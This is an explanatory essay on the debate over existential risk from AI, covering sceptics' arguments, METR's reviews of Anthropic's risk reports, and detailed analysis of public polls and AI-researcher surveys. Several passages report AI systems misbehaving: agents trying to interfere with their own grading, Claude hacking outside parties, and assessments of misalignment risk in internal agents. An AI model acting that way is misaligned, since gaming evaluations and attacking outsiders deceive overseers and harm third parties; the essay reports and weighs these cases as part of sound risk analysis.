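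The argument that the real danger is people rather than AI is right about a good deal. Most of the harm AI does today involves somebody's bad judgement, and the slower kind of existential catastrophe, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI, would result entirely from human frailty. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding where to spend money than for deciding whether to worry.

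### "It is too far off to matter"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that AI development is more like preparing to move the human race to Mars without asking what anyone will breathe there, because people are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable.

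A distant danger can still need early work if solving it takes a long time. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman argued that serious safety research was futile at that stage, like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His objection was reasonable then, but AI systems are now in use and researchers can test safety methods on them.

The best current version of the dismissal is that AI will change society slowly enough for people to find failures and correct them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the change will take decades, as it did with electricity, because inventing a method is quick but turning it into reliable products, and reorganising companies and laws around them, is slow. LeCun also expects gradual progress, field by field. He told his audience in Seoul that no superhuman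 AI could suddenly appear and dominate humanity, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

*Why They Disagree* compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy and finds that four of their disagreements follow from another, about how fast AI capability will arrive. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and that many good AI systems could keep a bad one in check, as spam filters do with spam. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction.

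The most detailed outside evidence on present danger comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It supports the sceptics about the risk today, but much less about the risk next year. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

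So present safety depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, which developers are working hard to extend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But METR thought these models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI that speeds up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks disaster is likely if progress continues at this speed, summarises METR's companion study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that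 AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. METR measured progress inside an AI company, while they argue that the rest of the world changes slowly. A better model in a laboratory doesn't make a hospital reorganise itself twice as fast. But a loss of control could happen before hospitals and other organisations adopt the technology. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. These agents work inside the companies that have the newest models and are building the next ones, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against them.

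The podcast optimists' claim that there is "no credible near-term path to superintelligence", which ten speakers gave as a reason, has therefore become harder to defend. Progress could still slow down, and METR's range is wide. But someone who relies on this dismissal now needs a reason to expect a slowdown, and the fact that superintelligence doesn't exist yet isn't one.

### "The warnings are marketing"

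Jordan's theory is that public companies, which must explain their results to shareholders every three months, find it convenient to say "we missed our target because we were saving humanity." He describes their calls for regulation as theatre, because they hope to control how they are regulated. LeCun told his Paris audience that such talk was partly a way for the companies to appear ethical.

A company can benefit from warning about a danger that is real, as burglar alarm companies do. But motive matters to readers who can't judge the argument themselves and must decide whom to trust. If the main reason to believe in the danger is that Anthropic's staff believe in it, then it is fair to consider Anthropic's interests.

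Financial interests can favour playing down the risk as well as exaggerating it. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played risks down. They also find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rush of investment in AI. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Yampolskiy's survey raises the same suspicion about the sceptics, since many AI researchers have careers and shares that depend on the field not slowing down. LeCun, for instance, runs a company that competes with the makers of language models, though a financial interest doesn't make either side wrong.

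A better test is whether a company accepts losses that one seeking only publicity would avoid. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin challenged Anthropic's record, and Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei said the company withheld its most capable class of models from general release between February and June because it lacked strong enough safeguards against hacking. He also said it refuses sales to Chinese-controlled companies, and blocks so many harmless biology questions that competitors use this to win customers.

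Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei called the deals ordinary business and said the company needed more flexibility in its commitments. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

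One item on Calvin's list doesn't fit the marketing theory well. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. The letter looks more like ordinary corporate damage control, since a company trying to sell its product by making it frightening would have had every reason to write the opposite.

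The idea that people warn about AI to promote their companies is even less convincing for people who leave those companies. Jordan said that employees who resign claim to give up money when they already have their stock options, but Jacob Coxon says he left before any of his shares had vested. Stephen Hawking, who warned about AI in 2014, had no AI company to promote.

### "It is a kind of religion"

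Comparing concern about AI risk to religion is appealing because both have a coming day of judgement, a small group that saw it first, and a promise of paradise if things go well. Yampolskiy's collection of insults from sceptics includes "crypto-religious" and "nerd Apocalypse". The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, "cultish". LeCun called the movement "super toxic" in an interview with Fortune (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

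*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes, without endorsing, a more careful case made by academic critics. Some critics trace the fear of AI to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, which include transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argue that these movements' ideas about humanity's destiny shaped the fear from the start. They also object that the people who worry about AI are too alike, mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds. If so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who reached the view separately.

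That is a fair point about how to count believers. But defenders reply that TESCREAL lumps together distinct ideas, and that whether AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on what else the people asking believe. Yampolskiy makes a similar mistake about people who reject the risk when he suggests that some do so because the prospect of cleverer machines hurts their self-worth. He may be right about their motives, but those motives aren't evidence about whether the machines are dangerous.

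The comparison would be more damaging if no evidence could count against the belief. Believers can explain any quiet year by saying that superintelligence hasn't arrived yet, but they also make claims about existing systems, and some of these have held up better than others. Agents have tried to interfere with their own grading, as safety researchers had warned, but modern language models don't much resemble the genie that takes every wish literally.

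METR, the organisation The Blaze complains about, is a good test case. The article lists METR's links to effective altruism and Anthropic. Its chief executive was close to the movement at university, and the organisation grew out of a group led by a former housemate of Amodei's. These links are a good reason to read METR's work critically. But in October its reviewers judged the present risk to be low, which doesn't fit the description of them as prophets of doom, and they criticised Anthropic's reasoning in the same document. According to Mowshowitz, the team that later found AI research speeding up hadn't expected to find much of an effect.

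## What does the public say when pollsters ask?

In US polls from autumn 2026, most people expressed worry about what AI might do to humanity, and only a small minority ruled the danger out. These results look very different from forum threads, which cannot show how common a view is. But how many people count as worried depends a good deal on how the pollster words the question and combines the answers.

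### The polls of autumn 2026

Public First, a London research firm working for Politico, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September, the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. About 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

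CBS News and YouGov questioned another 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), though respondents also expressed optimism about scientific advances. "Harm people" covers much milder outcomes than "destroy humanity", so someone who had read about that summer's hacks could answer yes without having any view on extinction.

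Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

In a poll published in early October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

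Being concerned about a possibility can mean thinking it is likely or thinking it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, while someone who puts it at 20% but has accepted it might say they are not. The words "could potentially" make the answers an even weaker guide to how likely people think extinction is, since almost anything could potentially happen.

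Far fewer people say that extinction from AI is likely than say they are concerned about it. Two polls taken days apart in April 2023 show the difference. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how likely extinction from AI was. It estimated that 9% of the population thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Many of the people who told YouGov they were concerned therefore probably thought that extinction was unlikely or a long way off.

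The Argument, an American magazine, asked a more recent likelihood question in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is a large share of voters, but far below 73%.

Pollsters can also raise the number by adding a condition. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the subject. Someone who expects good safeguards could agree with that without being worried.

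### One set of answers, several headlines

The answers to Politico's poll can be grouped in several ways, each giving a different but arithmetically correct summary. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (2026) ("Americans think AI could destroy humanity") gives the full results. Of the US adults surveyed, 17% thought destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate risk, 15% a very small one and 7% none. The remaining 15% couldn't answer.

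| Answers counted together | Share | A headline they would support |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | One in six Americans expects AI to destroy humanity |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | Just over a third see a serious risk |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | Most Americans see a real risk |
| Every answer that admits some risk | 78% | Nearly four in five think it could happen |
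| Moderate, very small or none | 48% | More Americans rate the risk moderate or lower than rate it high |
| Very small or none | 22% | Only one in five shrugs off the danger |

Whether a majority is worried depends on how one counts the 26% who chose "moderate". Politico counted them among the worried, which is defensible, since few people would accept a moderate risk of dying. But one respondent may have used "moderate" to mean a one in three chance and another to mean one in a hundred, and some people choose the middle option when they haven't thought about a question before.

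Politico's summary was that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Taken literally, "could" also covers people who saw a very small risk, so the figure should be 78%. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, changed "say" to "fear". Citing the same poll, Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the question was about the size of the risk, and a person can judge a risk to be moderate without fearing it.

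The result also depends on how people who don't know are counted. Leaving them out would raise Politico's 63% to 74%. Counting them as worried raises the figure even more. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* added the unsure to the 61% and reported that 78% saw a potential threat or were "not willing to say otherwise". Adding the unsure to those who disagreed would instead give 39%.

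None of these groupings shows that the public as a whole dismisses the risk. The 22% who saw little or no risk is a high estimate of how many people dismiss it, because someone can answer "very small" after careful thought. For example, an engineer who thinks the chance is one in a thousand and wants governments to reduce it would be in that group.

### Slowing down, and trust in the companies

Politico also asked whether companies should pause AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue for the sake of large benefits. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% favored a pause, 31% favored continuing, and 22% didn't know.

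Quinnipiac offered adults four choices about two weeks later, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies") reports the full results. In the poll, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose, 14% wanted them to keep the present pace, and 5% wanted them to speed up.

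Support for stopping was 48% in one poll and 30% in the other. Public opinion probably didn't change that much in two weeks. It is more likely that the results differed because Politico offered no middle option, so people who wanted companies to slow down had to choose between a halt and full speed. CBS News, whose poll fell between the two, found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it, which is closer to what Dario Amodei had just proposed than to a moratorium.

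Many people wanted caution long before the warnings of September. In August 2023, 72% of 1,001 voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported that 77% of respondents to the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. The other option was to rush and risk mistakes, which it is hard to imagine many people preferring, so the 23% who chose it are arguably the more interesting result.

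Many people also want the US to keep competing with China on AI, which may conflict with a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought this was important, though 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competition extremely or very important, compared with eight in ten for human control.

Most adults have little or no trust in AI company leaders. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% said not much, and 3% said a lot. In the same poll, 86% wanted the law to require independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The poll came out the day after the companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

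Politico found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look powerful, as many commenters claimed that month. This distrust of executives can coexist with a belief that they are sincere about the danger, since someone who builds a thing while believing it could kill everyone is not an obvious person to trust with it.

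### Party differences

Americans disagree about AI along party lines, but less than they do about most things. In the Politico poll, about 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, against about 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze pointed out that the same share of each side, 17%, thought destruction almost certain. The gap was mostly in the share who saw a "significant" risk, which was 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on 14 September, in the middle of the fieldwork, but a clear majority of his voters disagreed.

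The parties differ more about how serious the problem is and what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. In a YouGov and Economist survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

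In 2023 the difference was reversed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 70% of Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's agreed that AI could threaten humankind, GDN Online reported. The question was worded differently from Politico's, so the percentages aren't comparable across the years, but the order of the two groups suggests a reversal, and a repeated question shows the same one.

### Other countries

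Politico commissioned the same survey in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain on the same three days, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Between 55% and 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) ("People want to slow down AI development"). Worry on this scale is therefore not limited to the United States, though Americans may be more likely to feel certain, since 17% of them thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries.

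About half of the people surveyed in each country wanted a pause, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% wanted to continue. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reported the survey under the headline *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally").

French respondents were more divided over a pause if it meant falling behind other countries. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* ("A majority of French people see a real risk of humanity's destruction") reports that 62.3% of the 2,094 French respondents saw at least a moderate risk. But only 42.6% would accept France falling behind in return for safer AI, while 40.2% would rather take risks to stay in the race. Half of the men preferred to stay in the race, compared with 31% of the women. In Britain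 and Canada, about 53% would accept falling behind.

### The trend since 2023

Quinnipiac's 2023 and 2026 polls asked different questions, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that fear of extinction has risen sharply. In May 2023, 54% of 1,819 adults thought AI would threaten humanity, as The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported. In September 2026, 73% were concerned about human survival. The 2023 respondents had to decide whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, while the 2026 respondents chose a level of concern. Someone who expected AI to help but still worried a little would have been counted in the 73% but not in the 54%.

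Polls can show a trend only if they repeat a question in the same words, and few polls on AI do, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. The table lists the most useful repeated questions.

| Repeated question | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 50% in June 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
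| AI will do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, all adults | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 36% in late 2024 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023, 61% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023, 44% in September 2026 |

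General unease about AI existed well before the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that most of the increase in concern among people aged 30 and over came between 2021 and 2023. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, and in June 2026 it reached a majority, 55%, for the first time. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened that year after improving for two years.

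Quinnipiac's question about harm is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the warnings' effect. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). After a month of front pages about extinction, it was 53%, two points lower, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. So the warnings didn't make Americans as a whole noticeably more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives.

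Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell at first. YouGov (2023) repeated its April question to 1,989 adults that November and found 43% concerned that AI would end the human race. A survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024 found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. AI models improved a great deal between April 2023 and December 2024, but concern fell, perhaps because the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off.

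YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen steeply among liberals but was at its 2023 level among conservatives. Those figures don't show how much of the increase came that month. A March 2026 YouGov poll offers weak evidence. It asked about "a technology" ending the human race rather than AI in particular, so anyone who feared AI should logically have said yes, yet only 41% of Americans and 46% of Democrats were concerned. Democrats and liberals aren't quite the same people, but 46% of Democrats in March and 61% of liberals in September suggest that much of the rise came in between. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack and the July letter from AI company employees also came in those months, so the rise can't all be attributed to Coxon and Hubinger.

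The public already disliked where AI was going before the September warnings. The warnings may well have increased fear of extinction on the left, but there is no sign that they did so on the right, where Trump was calling that fear a hoax.

### What people worry about first

All these figures measure prompted concern. When a question leaves people to choose among many worries, extinction drops a long way down the list.

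The Argument asked 3,008 voters to name their two most important issues, and 6% named AI. In the same sample, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so but did not name it as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and named AI. Voters who expected extinction were only slightly more likely to name AI than everyone else, at roughly one in 13 compared with about one in 18. The result is startling, but "don't care", in Jain's headline, is too strong, because people can care a great deal about an issue they rank third.

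The public's leading worries about AI are more immediate, such as privacy, jobs and misinformation. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April 2026 in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. For American jobs, the figures were 56% and 21%. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, twice as many as feared that a technology would end the human race.

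When pollsters have asked about likely causes of human extinction, AI has not been the top answer. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, AI ranked below all four other specific threats on the list, and only about 4% of people put it first.

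The public also tends to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many forum users had said the same. But respondents could pick only one, so the 52% must include many people who fear both.

AP-NORC reporters interviewed some of the poll's respondents afterwards. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, raised jobs first, imagining a train of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Then he brought up *Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was going. One interview can't represent the country, but it shows how a person can fear both job losses and uncontrolled AI while planning their life around only one of them.

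### Worried people who use AI

Americans have continued to use AI despite distrusting it. YouGov (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% had used AI and 23% used it regularly, while 58% trusted it little or not at all. Quinnipiac subtitled its March 2026 release "Americans' AI Use Increases While Views On It Sour". Younger adults are more likely than older ones to have used AI, but in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were also more worried about its speed than people over 60.

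People can use AI products and still sincerely worry that AI might destroy humanity. The danger they are asked about comes from future systems, and asking today's chatbot for a recipe does almost nothing to bring those systems closer. Someone who stopped using it would lose something useful and barely reduce the risk. People who worry about climate change still fly for much the same reason. Evan Hubinger, who works for a company that makes AI models, also distinguishes between present and future systems.

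In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. People are bad at rating their own knowledge, but the result suggests that the worry also doesn't come simply from ignorance of the technology.

The low priority voters give AI is better evidence that their belief in the risk is shallow than their use of chatbots is, because naming an issue to a pollster takes no effort. But voters may also leave AI off the list because no candidate seems able to do anything about it. The Argument's poll also came before the summer's hacks and the September warnings, so the 6% figure may be out of date.

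Belief about extinction seems unsettled. The share of people who say they are worried varies by tens of points with the wording, and it fell 10 points in less than two years on the same YouGov question. When Politico asked Americans about the risk, 15% couldn't give any answer. Support for caution looks much firmer. Large majorities have preferred slower development in differently worded polls since 2023, and most people in both parties want human control to be a priority. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* interpreted Politico's 63% similarly, as a measure of how deeply people dislike AI and a poor guide to whether it will kill them.

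Jain thinks opinions like these can harden quickly once a danger stops being theoretical, and compares them to opinions on abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but it was hard to tell from those polls how badly Republicans would suffer after the Court did so. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

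## What do AI researchers and forecasters think?

Pollsters can sample the public from a register or a large panel, but there is no register of AI researchers, so anyone who surveys them has to decide who counts. The main surveys covered different groups of people and different disasters. Typical estimates of the probability of disaster range from well under 1% among superforecasters to 25% among leaders of the AI safety field, and people within the same group often disagree by more than that.

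### The 2023 survey

The most quoted figure, a 5% chance of catastrophe, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 took part in October 2023. The results came out in January 2024 and the peer-reviewed version in October 2025, so the answers can look newer than they are.

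All participants got a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to assume that someone eventually builds such machines, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also got one question chosen at random from three that were more direct.

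| Outcome in the question | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The 10% for loss of control looks illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, but most of the gap comes from people favoring round numbers. If 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median drops to the next round number down, 5%. If 51% do, the median is 10%.

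About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In a question put to about a quarter of the participants, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone could hold all these views at once, for example by thinking that most people fear the wrong thing.

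Researchers did not become more pessimistic after ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. But the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there had been another round in 2024, with results "coming soon". In December 2024 AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which some readers seem to have mistaken for the new results. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey "from December 2024" in which a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. These are most likely the 2023 answers in a new chart. Whichever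 year they are from, they support Hanania's conclusion that an outsider can't simply defer to a field whose answers are this far apart.

### How to read the 5%

A median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, while a mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. If the most worried researcher's estimate were 95% instead, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

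*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey in which researchers were asked how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The median is closer to what an ordinary researcher thinks, while the mean gives weight to the most alarmed researchers, which matters if they might be right. Neither figure should therefore be read as the single expert estimate.

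The popular science site IFLScience reported the median of 5% as the "mean prediction", but the mean was three times as high. The figure is also easy to misread as meaning that 5% of researchers expect extinction. Readers can't tell from the median alone that one of the five imaginary researchers thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, or that three put the chance at 5% or more.

Even specialists can confuse probabilities with shares of people, as Field (2025) seems to do in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field writes that when AI Impacts asked when AI would exceed human performance, "10% answered 2026". AI Impacts actually reports the year by which its respondents, taken together, see a 10% chance of this happening. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2027.

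News coverage also tended to mention only extinction, although researchers had given a probability for extinction *or* severe and permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction. It suspects the share is low, partly because some participants described other disasters in their free-form answers.

### The dispute over the survey

Soon after the results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that several researchers thought the survey was slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and he objected that some asked people to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts.

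That assumption appears in the question about five outcomes but not in the three direct questions about extinction. If it had inflated people's answers, the five-outcome question should have produced higher numbers, but its mean was 9%, against 16.2% for the broadest direct question. The comparison is imperfect because splitting 100% five ways may lower the estimate for every outcome, but it doesn't support the claim that the assumption inflated answers.

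Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. This is a stronger objection, because two people who both answered 5% may have had different events in mind. Grace told the magazine that it was still important to find out whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover it.

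Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations, as she had, leaving junior people to answer. Omitting the conferences left a real gap, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers.

Critics also noted that AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, some of which had backed campaigns about AI's existential risks. Grace said that criticism was probably hard to head off, but pointed to an article she had written with counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ, she adds that much of the survey's funding went to paying participants $50 each, to persuade people with no special interest in the subject to answer. She argues that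 it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias to please a funder who wanted biased results.

The most serious doubt concerns the people who never replied. Only 15% of those invited took part, and if worried researchers were keener to answer, the results exaggerate the field's worry. AI Impacts has several answers to this:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
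- About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have walked out when extinction came up.
- People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond than others, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. That bias would make the overall result too low.
- Participants who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

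The last of these is the most convincing, because someone who can barely remember thinking about superintelligence is unlikely to have filled in a questionnaire to warn others about it. People who find such questions silly may still have deleted the email, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 for their reasons, only 12 replied, and 2 of them said one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

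Dietterich also doubted that most participants were doing a careful risk analysis, and Grace largely agrees. Other answers in the survey show how rough the guesses were. Researchers put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but on machines being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Probability estimates can also vary enormously with the format of the question. In one experiment, members of the public put the chance of extinction at about 5% when asked for a percentage. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was about 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her second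 point is plausible for people who work with numbers all day, but nobody seems to have tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers.

Grace claims only that the survey disproves what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the true median is 5% or 2%.

### The worry that comes first

University College London asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting 3,718 answers by hand. The answers came from people in industry, universities and government in more than 90 countries.

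The most common worry was malicious use, which only 10.6% of researchers named, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Fewer researchers named existential risk (3.4%) than hype about AI (5.1%), while 4.0% named alignment and control and 1.0% named the loss of human agency or meaning. An answer could fall under more than one heading, so existential risk, alignment and control, and loss of agency or meaning together cover between 4% and 8.4% of researchers. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

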